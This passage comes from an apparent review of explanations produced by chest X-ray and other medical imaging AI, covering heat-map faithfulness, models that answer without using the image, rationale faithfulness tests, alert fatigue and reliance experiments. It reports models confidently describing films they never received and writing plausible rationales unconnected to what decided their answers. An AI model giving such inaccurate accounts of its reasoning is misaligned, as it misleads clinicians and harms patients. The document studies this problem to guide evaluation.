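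For a department that wants fewer false flags, the convolutional network's confidence was a better filter than its maps in Hanoi. There, 56.6% of its flags were false. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered that to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it to 50.3%. On the NIH films, choosing flags by their maps was slightly worse than keeping them all.

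The likely reason is that a confident false flag comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map highlights the chest just as a true flag's map does. A radiologist could do better than this measure, which registers only whether the highlighting is on the lungs and heart, because a radiologist would notice that the brightest spot is a nipple shadow. Chapagai and colleagues had no radiologists look at the maps, so their study shows that the maps fail as an automatic alarm but does not show what a careful reader could learn from them.

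### Heat maps from models that write

Vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in words, can also produce heat maps. These often show attention, the weight the model gives each part of the image as it writes. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, tested whether attention maps on chest films are faithful. For most of the models, they divided each film into 256 squares, covered one at a time and recorded how much the model's answer shifted. A faithful map would highlight the squares that shifted the answer most when covered.

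For three versions of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, the correlation between how strongly the maps highlighted a square and how important the square was ranged from −0.05 to −0.17. The highlighted squares were, if anything, a little less important than the rest. On a second set of films, from Vietnam, the correlations were 0.05 to 0.06, which is still close to no relation.

LLaVA-RAD seemed to do better, with a correlation of 0.14, but the model gave the same answer without the film 99.1% of the time. Covering a square therefore changed almost nothing, and there was little for the map to match.

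Sadanandan and Behzadan contrast these models with two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers, whose maps passed the paper's location tests. The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because one of the classifiers put 20.9% of its highlighting inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the 21.4% for MedGemma's best attention map. The stronger evidence against the attention maps is that covering the highlighted squares had so little effect.

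### Answers that don't depend on the film

The results for LLaVA-RAD raise a more basic problem. If a model would give the same answer without the film, a description of the film cannot explain why the model gave that answer.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (June 2026) tested this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film shows pneumonia. They kept each question the same and changed the film. In one test they swapped it for another patient's film with the opposite answer, so a model that had read the original correctly should change its answer. They tested eight systems, five of which received both the film and the question.

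One of those five, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. Another, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed its answer about as often when the new film had the same finding as when it didn't. The other three used the film to some extent, but they kept 46% to 52% of their correct answers when the new film made the opposite answer correct.

That last figure may overstate how often the models ignore the film. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that sees only the film, with no question to take hints from, and it still kept about 40% of its correct answers after the swap. It must have misread many of the new films. Much of what looks like the other three models ignoring the film may therefore be misreading too.

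A language model that never received a film scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, more than any of the three models that used films. It mostly answered yes, which was always correct. On questions that required the film, the best of the three models averaged 63.4% across films with and without the finding, compared with 53.0% for the model without films and 50% for guessing. Two radiologists who read 200 of the cases scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

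Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out the area where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 17.5% to 33.5% of the three models' correct answers, while blacking out an area of the same size in a corner changed 3% to 10%. In most cases, the model still answered yes without the marked area. If it had also reported a hazy patch there, that patch could not have decided the answer. Some of those answers may have depended on other signs of the same disease, since 176 of the 452 cases had other marked areas that stayed visible. But in the 276 cases with only one marked area, blacking it out still changed only 13.3% to 37.6% of the correct answers. The study collected answers, not rationales, so it did not test any rationale directly, but its results limit what a rationale could truthfully claim.

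Models will also describe films they never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark with the films removed. On new questions, it beat the leading models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

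A missing film is a small practical danger, because hospital software can easily check that the file arrived. Some models also detect that no chest film was provided. When Lotfinia and colleagues showed Gemma-4-26B a photograph of a cat, it usually replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". *Mirage* shows a more serious problem with rationales. A model with no film can write a fluent paragraph about a hazy lower lobe, so such a paragraph is no evidence that the model found the haze on the film.

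### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Developers now train models to write out their reasoning. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model trained first on examples of step-by-step reasoning and then with rewards for its list of abnormalities. Such rewards can make the findings more accurate, but they do not check whether the written steps led to those findings.

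A rationale is faithful only if the film determines what the model writes and what the model writes determines its answer. Either condition can fail while the other holds, so passing a test of one doesn't show that the rationale is faithful.

Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether medical models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They had LLaVA-Med and MedGemma write their reasoning about a radiology image, changed one clinical detail in it, such as "enlarged" to "normal", and had the model answer again with the edited text in place of its own reasoning. The answer changed to match the edited text 73.5% of the time for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% of the time for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers.

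When the researchers presented the same edited text as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med followed it only 33.3% of the time. A tester who used only that method would have concluded that the model mostly ignores its stated reasons. The images also included head and abdomen scans, so the rates for chest films alone could differ.

This is the most encouraging result so far for written rationales, but it doesn't show that they describe the patient correctly. LLaVA-Med largely followed its own text here, but a version of it answered yes to every question in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, whatever the film showed. A model can write a stock description and then reason from it consistently. Its rationale would then accurately describe how it reached the answer but be wrong about the patient.

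In *CheXthought*, Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' findings depended on the film by blacking out the part that contained each finding and checking whether the models still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47.4% of cases. In a separate comparison, three radiologists who did not know the source of each rationale gave MedGemma's reasoning an average score of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 4.81 for reasoning by other radiologists. Radiologists therefore rated MedGemma's rationales highly, even though the model often reported a finding after the evidence for it had been removed.

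The 47.4% may be somewhat too high, because a pneumothorax appears as a dark area on the film and a black patch over the lung might look like one. The figure for pneumothorax was 75%. A low figure can also be misleading. Qwen3-VL, a general model, kept reporting the finding in only 19.6% of cases, but on other films it identified just 4.3% of the abnormal ones, so it may have reported very little overall.

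Training can strengthen this connection. Sharma and colleagues collected spoken reasoning from 501 radiologists and trainees, who also traced on the film where they were looking, and used it to train a version of Qwen3-VL. The new model still reported the hidden finding in 4% of cases, and it identified about as many abnormalities as MedGemma. Training did not make its Grad-CAM maps resemble the radiologists' tracings, so a department that judged the model by those maps would have missed the improvement. When given no film, the model reported findings every time, as the other models did.

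*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) proposes a stricter test of the model's stated reasons. If a rationale cites a blunted corner at the base of the lung, the tester edits the image to remove the blunting and asks the model again. The answer may reasonably stay the same if other signs are enough to support it, but the new rationale must no longer cite a blunted corner. A hospital could run a simple version of this test on a few hundred of its own films before showing rationales to anyone.

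Checking that the answer, confidence score and rationale agree would not be enough. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that read breast X-rays, all three were largely detached from the image, and that agreement among them did not mean the reasoning was sound. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, confidence was no higher when a correct answer depended on the marked area than when it did not. But confidence had at least some value for the classifiers that Chapagai and colleagues tested, which is a reason not to apply results from one kind of software to the other.

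The side named in a rationale deserves its own check, because a physician who reads "left pneumothorax" may put a tube into the left side of the chest. When Bhowal and Mahanta changed the side in the written reasoning, LLaVA-Med's answer followed only 17.2% of the time, its lowest rate for any clinical detail. MedGemma's followed 47.4% of the time, below its overall rate of 61.6%, though it followed changes to density and location even less often. Both rates come from small samples, 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma.

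## How a clinical alert differs from an explanation the AI offers unasked

Even a faithful explanation does no good if physicians don't read it. Alert research suggests that most of them won't, but nearly all of it concerns drug warnings and reminders, so applying it to chest X-rays takes an argument by analogy. The argument has four steps:

1. Physicians dismiss most warnings quickly.
2. They do so because each warning carries little useful information for the attention it takes.
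3. An unrequested explanation, which appears without the physician asking for it, makes the same demand on attention.
4. Physicians will therefore give an unrequested explanation only a few seconds.

The conclusion is probably right about text. The weakest step in the argument is the claim that alerts and unasked explanations demand equal attention, because an alert requires a click even if nobody reads it, while an explanation beside the X-ray takes almost no effort until somebody reads it.

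### Quick dismissals

Physicians dismiss most warnings quickly. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, followed one new alert at a hospital in Singapore for its first 20 months. The alert prompted physicians to consider removing a urinary catheter that had been in place for a long time and could cause an infection. Over that period, 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They closed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13% in under one.

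The 91.2% dismissal rate overstates how often physicians rejected the advice. An unanswered alert reappeared whenever a physician reopened the patient's record, and each physician saw it about eight times per patient on average. A physician who closed it seven times and removed the catheter on the eighth would have a dismissal rate of 88%. Physicians also sometimes override an alert but plan to follow up. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* found that in 650 of 742 overrides of a blood-pressure alert, physicians said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

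Neither point hurts the argument, which needs only that physicians spend little time on each message.

### Low value or habit

The usual explanation is that physicians dismiss warnings quickly because most give them little information. Ancker and colleagues cite research from other fields in which frequent false alarms made people less responsive, whether or not they realized they had learned that the alarm was unreliable.

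Wang and colleagues propose habit as another cause. They gave each physician a habit score, which started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new score = old score + α × (response − old score)

The habit score counts each dismissal as 1 and any other response as 0, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65, and acting on the next alert lowers it only to 0.59. When a physician's score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first alert to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

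If physicians dismiss alerts out of habit, they may dismiss a useful message as quickly as a useless one. The study can't fully separate habit from the alert's low value, though, because the score consists of past dismissals. A physician with a good reason to keep every catheter in place would also score high. Physicians spent nearly six seconds on the alert the first time, and it gave them a general statement about infections that was the same for every patient. They probably started dismissing it because it was of little use and continued out of habit.

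In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested software in Nairobi clinics that used a language model to review clinicians' notes during the visit. OpenAI, which made the model, funded the study and helped analyse it. A serious concern produced a red pop-up that clinicians had to acknowledge, a moderate one a yellow bell that they could ignore, and no concern a green tick. For each colour, the model also wrote a rationale and suggested an action.

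The colours were informative, since independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits that ended with a red diagnosis and 21% of those that ended with a green one. Yet at first, clinicians who saw the pop-ups left a red concern unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who never saw them. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, then sped up the software, adjusted the thresholds, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the pop-ups and stayed at 40% among their colleagues.

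Good information was therefore not enough. Some of it came too late, because the software was slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect medicines. Other clinicians may have needed to see a few good alerts before they believed the next one. The low-value claim is more accurate if weakened to say that physicians dismiss warnings they don't expect to help them at that moment. This version also fits explanations better, since physicians have to decide whether to read an explanation before they know what it contains.

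### What an explanation costs

An explanation beside the X-ray requires no click. It also concerns the image the physician is already examining, so reading it doesn't mean leaving one task and then resuming it, which may be the main burden of a pop-up alert. An unread explanation therefore takes much less of the physician's time and attention than an unread alert.

An explanation offered unasked takes longer to read than an alert. If a radiologist read 100 chest films a day and each came with 100 words of reasons, reading them all at four words a second would take about 42 minutes a day. The median clinician at Duke University spent less than a minute a month on common alerts. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment on breast cancer decisions in which the most detailed of four levels of explanation led to worse results than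 the least detailed, especially in decision time.

Interrupting physicians less doesn't ensure that they follow a message. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* covers a hospital whose alerts interrupted physicians as little as possible. Physicians there overrode 61.9% of alerts, which is low compared with other studies, but the rate rose over 18 months, especially among those who received the most alerts.

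Eye tracking shows more directly what physicians do with explanations they can ignore. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) had 19 intensive care physicians treat a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A screen showed AI advice on drug and fluid doses, some of it deliberately unsafe, along with four kinds of explanation. The physicians' eyes settled on the screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the advice itself. The explanations averaged 94 looks with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but a study of 19 physicians is too small to confirm that difference. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* also reports that physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice but not to its explanations.

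### Seconds on the message, longer on the film

A message that takes a physician a few seconds to read can lead them to spend much longer on the image. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of breast screening at 12 German sites. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the location of the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion.

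The median reading time for examinations in this highly suspicious group was 99 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those the software put in neither its suspicious nor its normal group. Some of the difference must come from harder images, and the 99 seconds include the first look. But radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), so they can hardly have closed those alerts unread. The alert had no paragraphs to read, so the extra time was probably spent on the mammogram.

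The argument from alerts therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that physicians will spend only a few seconds on text they didn't request but may study the film for much longer if a short message gives them a reason to look again.

### Alert and explanation compared

The table compares a typical drug warning with an unrequested explanation of a chest X-ray result.

| | Drug alert | Unrequested explanation |
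|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A rule detects a problem | Any result, even a normal one |
| Timing | After the physician has chosen, and against that choice | Often while the physician is still deciding |
| Subject | A risk to the patient | How the software reached its result |
| Author | People, in advance | Usually a model, for this film |
| Checking | The physician trusts it or looks it up | The physician can compare some of it with the film |
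| Ignoring it | Usually means rejecting the advice | May go along with accepting the result |

Timing affects how physicians take advice. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023), physicians discussed software that predicts sepsis. They often found its predictions, which were meant for the final decision, too late to help. Some felt that the software challenged their authority, and one doubted that it would matter whether the risk score was 10% or 90%. An earlier explanation avoids this conflict but can bias the physician's reading of the X-ray. Early messages can also be badly timed. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

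A clinical alert warns the physician of a risk to the patient, which is a reason to act, while an explanation of the AI's reasoning only helps the physician decide whether to believe the result. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a language model's account of its own answer is not a true explanation, so presenting it as one misleads users. For example, "blunted corner at the base of the right lung" describes the patient and implies that this finding is why the model reported fluid. A physician can check the film for the blunted corner, but not whether it led the model to report fluid.

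A hospital committee can approve the wording of a drug alert once, before thousands of physicians see it. Text that an AI writes for each case is harder to review. Penda's software made more than 8,000 model calls a day, so staff could read only a sample of the responses. In an audit of 100 outputs from an earlier version, they rated 85 as good or outstanding and none as unsafe. This is reassuring, but if one response in 200 were harmful, a sample of 100 would include no harmful responses about 60% of the time.

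The main advantage of an explanation over a drug alert is that the physician can check it. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) asked 56 medical students and physicians whether each of 24 chest films showed fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for six films. Half of the participants could open a card that told them where on the film to look and what to look for. When the advice was wrong, this group's eyes moved between the advice and the film 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 in the other group, and they looked at the film for 5.1 seconds, compared with 4.3. The card gave no diagnosis, score or heat map, so it was useful only to someone who went back to the film. Looking more doesn't necessarily lead to better judgment, and Han and colleagues don't treat it as proof of improved diagnosis.

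The last row of the table matters most for anyone measuring explanations. A physician who closes the clarithromycin warning and keeps the order has usually rejected the advice. A physician who skips a three-sentence explanation of a pneumothorax may have already seen the collapsed lung, may trust the software enough not to want its reasons, or may think the finding is wrong. A hospital can't tell which from a log of unread explanations, so it has to record separately whether the physician accepted the finding.

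### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection, which has marked suspicious spots on mammograms since long before current AI, falls between an alert and an unasked explanation. As with an alert, the software detects something, its mark appears after the radiologist's own reading, and ignoring the mark means rejecting it. But the radiologist can immediately check the mark against the image, as with a good explanation.

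*Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks that detection software made on mammograms. Most of the marks were false positives, but the software still increased the number of cancers found by 19.5%.

Estimates of how often radiologists dismiss the software's correct marks run from about 9% to 71%. Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver (2012) reported the highest figure in *Clinically missed cancer*. Eight radiologists read 300 mammograms, 66 of them from women whose cancer the original screening had missed. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, the software correctly marked an average of 13 cancers that each radiologist had overlooked, and the radiologists ignored an average of 9.25 of them. Less experienced radiologists ignored fewer.

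In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) found a much lower rate, with readers dismissing 22 of 119 correctly marked cancers (18%). In a later British trial, readers ignored 16 of roughly 172 (about 9%), according to AuntMinnie's *Why are correct CAD marks ignored*.

Nishikawa and colleagues counted only marks on cancers that the reader had just overlooked, whereas the two lower figures include cancers that the reader would have found anyway. In Gilbert and colleagues' study, the original screening had already caught 80 of the 119 cancers. If the readers recognised all 80, the 22 dismissals all fell on the other 39, a rate of 56%. So 71% is the more relevant estimate for a mark that contradicts the reader, although it comes from a set of unusually difficult cancers.

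An alert might help more if it gave a reason. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* argues that radiologists often miss a cancer because they misjudge a spot they have seen, so a mark that gives only the location adds little. The researchers hid all the marks until a reader clicked on a suspicious region, then showed the outline of any mark there with a score for how likely it was to be cancer. At a low rate of false alarms, nine readers detected 25.1% of the cancers without this system and 34.8% with it, and reading with it took hardly any longer. The four radiologists improved from 24.9% to 29.3%, and the five other readers from 25.2% to 39.2%.

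*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared marks shown on request with marks shown automatically, using 12 readers. Marks on request raised the readers' performance score from 0.57 to 0.62, while automatic marks left it unchanged. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, readers saw fewer false marks when marks appeared on request because they clicked only on regions that interested them.

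A mark's size can also convey information. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, the software drew larger marks on regions it rated more suspicious. Readers recalled 94% of the women whose tumour mass had a large mark and 71% of those with a small one. Larger marks also led to more false recalls, 10% against 5% for masses on normal mammograms. The larger marks may also have been on more obvious tumours, which could explain part of the difference in recall among women with tumours.

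How often a mark appears probably matters more than how it looks. Gilbert and colleagues' software marked 64% of normal mammograms, and readers recalled only 7% of the women concerned. The German software showed its alert for fewer than one examination in 100, and radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis.

### Other borderline cases

A triage flag with no location is an alert about the order of work, since it appears before anyone has made a decision it could oppose. The closest evidence comes from the German study, where the software tagged 59% of mammograms as normal in the worklist. Radiologists read these in a median of 16 seconds. They still sent 8,032 of the 154,891 to a conference of colleagues for a second look, which led to 20 cancer diagnoses. The tag may have made radiologists read faster, or the software may have picked images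 that were easy to read.

When the AI puts its rationale in a draft report, a radiologist who ignores a sentence in the draft still signs it, whereas a physician who ignores a drug alert keeps her own order. Inattention to the draft therefore leads to over-reliance, meaning that the radiologist accepts AI advice that is wrong. The rationale also gives the radiologist more text to verify, and the physician who receives the report may mistake it for the radiologist's own reasoning.

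An alert system would not produce three paragraphs on a normal film, because nothing has gone wrong. If radiologists spent 16 seconds on a normal chest film, as they did on mammograms tagged normal, reading about 64 words would take all of that time and leave none for the image. Some sign that the software has finished is still useful. In Nairobi, clinicians who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming, so Penda added a green tick.

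A notice that the AI has low confidence in its finding works like an alert, except that it casts doubt on the AI's result instead of the physician's decision. *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare* (2022) tested such notices with radiologists and non-radiologists. All the non-radiologists wanted the low-confidence notice. A notice that the AI's explanation looked abnormal was the least popular, partly because participants often noticed the abnormality themselves. A physician who skips the low-confidence notice will trust the finding too much, so the notice belongs beside the finding, not at the end of a paragraph.

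### What the alert research predicts

The comparison leads to four predictions about explanations of chest X-rays. Only the first three come from alert research.

1. **Repeated text will lose readers fastest.** Physicians in Singapore had more than halved their response time by the sixtieth catheter alert. A radiologist could see a stock sentence about pneumonia 60 times within days, while an emergency physician might take weeks. Text that names something specific on the film should hold readers longer, and the prediction fails if reading time falls just as fast for both.

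2. **Physicians will seldom open detail that they have to request.** The mammography readers are a partial exception, since they clicked on about half of the false regions and most of the true ones. So are the Nairobi clinicians, who used an earlier version of their software in about 60% of visits although they had to click a button to get its advice. But in both cases people were requesting the advice itself. Reasons for a finding that is already on the screen should get fewer clicks, except when the physician doubts the finding.

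3. **Detail will be wasted where the reader and the AI agree.** A physician who has already seen the pneumothorax has little use for an argument that it is there. Disagreement gives a reason to read, but may not be enough, because the intensive care physicians looked harder at unsafe advice without clearly looking harder at its explanations.

4. **Unread explanations can raise trust.** An unread drug alert has no obvious way to make a physician more confident in the software, but an unread explanation might, simply because the software seems to have reasons. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes research by Langer and colleagues in which people noticed when a reason was missing but could be satisfied by one with no real content. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust wrong information, especially when they knew little about the subject,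 which makes non-specialists the group to worry about. The intensive care physicians gave the explanations an average of 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind had no relation to how much they had looked at it. To test the prediction, researchers could give some readers an explanation without content and others none, and count how many wrong findings each group accepts.

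## What explanations do to diagnostic accuracy

An explanation usually makes a physician more likely to follow the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong. In most experiments the AI is right much more often than it is wrong, so explanations tend to raise average accuracy. They have seldom helped physicians notice the AI's mistakes, though that is the main reason people give for wanting explanations.

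### Rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice

Over-reliance is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as when a physician sends home a patient with a collapsed lung because the software reported the X-ray as normal. Under-reliance is rejecting AI advice that is right, as when a physician dismisses a correct pneumothorax flag as a skin fold and leaves the collapsed lung untreated.

Average accuracy can hide changes in under-reliance and over-reliance. Suppose a physician reads 100 films for pneumonia with software that is right about 80 of them. She accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so she is right about 80 films. After the hospital adds explanations, she accepts 78 of the right answers and rejects 2 of the wrong ones, so she is still right about 80. A study that reported only her average accuracy would show no effect, even though her under-reliance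 errors fell from 8 to 2 and her over-reliance errors rose from 12 to 18.

To see how explanations affect diagnostic accuracy, researchers have to include some wrong advice and report the results for right and wrong advice separately. That takes a lot of cases, because a realistic AI makes few mistakes. Averages can also hide differences between physicians. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* reports that help from AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'.

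### Marks on chest films, 2022 to 2024

The earlier experiments with chest X-rays mostly tested boxes and coloured overlays. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 222 radiologists and internal or emergency physicians. Each read eight films with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis, and the analysis used six. Some films had a mark showing where the disease was. The AI was simulated, and the researchers labelled some advice as coming from an AI and the rest as from a radiologist.

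Marks raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41 points (p = 0.120). The first result is only just statistically significant and the second is not, but this doesn't establish that the two groups benefited differently. On the hardest film, marks seem to have helped the radiologists considerably too.

All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a reader who believed all of it would have scored 100%. The marks could reduce under-reliance, but the experiment could not detect over-reliance.

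In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University ran an experiment with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Three-quarters of the participants were residents. They read eight chest X-rays and, after opening each one, saw advice from ChestAId, an invented AI that the researchers described as comparable to an expert. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Physicians could accept, edit or discard it.

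Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical example of the suggested disease next to the patient's X-ray, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation. The table shows how often physicians reached the right diagnosis.

| | With boxes | With example films |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
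| AI advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The 7.5-point gap for right advice is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.5-point gap for wrong advice could easily be due to chance, but each physician saw only two such films, so the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice and were quicker to align their diagnosis with it, whether it was right or wrong. They did not rate boxes as clearly more useful or feel more confident with them, so they probably didn't realise the boxes were affecting them.

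About three in four physicians got the diagnosis wrong when the advice was wrong. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, because the researchers had picked some films for their known pitfalls. Nobody read the films without AI, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors came from over-reliance. Everyone also received some kind of explanation, so it can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

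In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 113 American radiologists whether each of 50 chest films showed a lung lesion; seven did. They randomly assigned the radiologists to see either a real algorithm's score for each film or the score and a heat map.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lesion films and the share of clear films that a reader gets right. A reader who called every film clear would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Radiologists with heat maps reached 83.8% and those without reached 79.1%, a gain of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from clear films. These figures work out to about 10 false positives among the 43 clear films for radiologists with heat maps and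 about 14 for those without.

The results look less favourable when split by whether the AI was right. Radiologists with heat maps followed its right answers more often (82.1% against 72.4%), but they also overruled fewer of its wrong answers (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 50 films, so the second difference is uncertain. It also implies that the radiologists averaged about 39 or 40 correct films with heat maps and 35 or 36 without, against 45 for the AI alone. But the AI missed two of the seven lesions, while the radiologists missed fewer than one on average.

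Senoner and colleagues compare their result with a 2023 *JAMA* experiment that used written patient cases. In that experiment, adding explanations to the AI's results raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the AI results and explanations, and Senoner and colleagues suspect that this lowered participants' trust in the rest. If so, a hospital whose software often gives bad explanations could lose the benefit of the good ones.

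### Written reasons

More recent experiments have tested written explanations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital 15 written cases each, without X-rays. For each case, students divided 100 points among five possible diagnoses, saw a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more money for more accurate answers. The researchers randomly assigned some students to also see reasons for the recommendation, such as "pain in the lower right abdomen and a raised white cell count" for appendicitis. ChatGPT-4o was correct in 73.4% of the cases.

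Accuracy here means the share of points that a student put on the right diagnosis. According to the abstract, reasons raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The main table gives 6.3 and 4.9, and the text gives 6.0 and 4.4. The working paper doesn't explain these differences. The direction of both effects is the same in all three places, but the size of the benefit varies much more than the size of the harm.

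Reasons affected students differently depending on whether their first diagnosis was right.

| Student's first diagnosis | Effect of reasons when AI was right | Effect of reasons when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.6 | −14.4 |
| Wrong | +13.8 | −1.3 |

Good reasons barely helped students who already had the right answer, and bad reasons hurt them a lot. But most of the harm came from the recommendation itself. In cases where the AI was wrong, students who were right at first had put 79.9 points on the right diagnosis. They left 35.7 points there after seeing a wrong recommendation without reasons, and 21.3 after seeing one with reasons. The recommendation alone therefore lowered the score by about 44 points, and the reasons lowered it by about 14 more.

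Khanna and colleagues also estimated how accurate the students must have believed the AI to be. If a student's probability for a diagnosis is p, and an AI that is right a share a of the time recommends it, Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

new p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a) / 4)

The formula includes a 4 because the AI's wrong answer could be any of the four other diagnoses. If the AI is right 73.4% of the time, a student who is 40% confident in a diagnosis should become 88% confident when the AI suggests it. When the AI was right, students who saw its reasons changed their confidence as if it were right 88.2% of the time, which would take the same student to 95%.

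Students seemed to assume the AI was more accurate after reading its reasons, and the increase was about the same whether the AI was right (from 83.9% to 88.2%) or wrong (from 75.8% to 79.2%). Good reasons can justify more trust, since they may point to a symptom the student overlooked, but reading reasons for a wrong diagnosis should have lowered students' trust.

Showing uncertainty did not solve the problem. Some students saw probabilities for several diagnoses instead of a single recommendation. When the AI was wrong and gave no reasons, these students put 18.2 points on the right diagnosis, compared with 10.4 for students who saw a single recommendation. When it was wrong and gave reasons, the figures fell to 11.6 and 7.3, which cut the advantage of showing probabilities by nearly half.

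*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared prose explanations with other kinds, using real AI models and photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one part, 623 people without medical training each judged which of 12 moles were melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI judged 10 of the 12 correctly. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed from their unaided judgment, in percentage points.

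| What people saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar past images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. GPT-4V, a language model that can take images, wrote the written explanations, which supported whatever the diagnostic model had predicted. When the diagnostic model called one harmless but unusual mole melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. It seldom invented features and mostly pointed to ambiguous ones, which someone without training couldn't easily dispute.

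The other part of the study tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI and about 21 percentage points more often with it. The prediction alone helped most and the written explanation least, though the 8.1-point gap could be due to chance (p = 0.268). Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it.

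Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians from wrong advice. This conclusion calls for caution because the physicians' starting accuracy was only 11.5%, so wrong advice could not lower it much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one has over-relied on the AI, but her score stays the same. Still, 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, so expertise probably gives some protection.

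Xu and colleagues counted physicians as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was also right. The share of deferential physicians was higher when they saw the AI's answer before making their own judgment, and the increase was largest, at 19 percentage points, among those who saw written explanations. Average final accuracy was about the same whichever came first.

### How accurate the AI has to be

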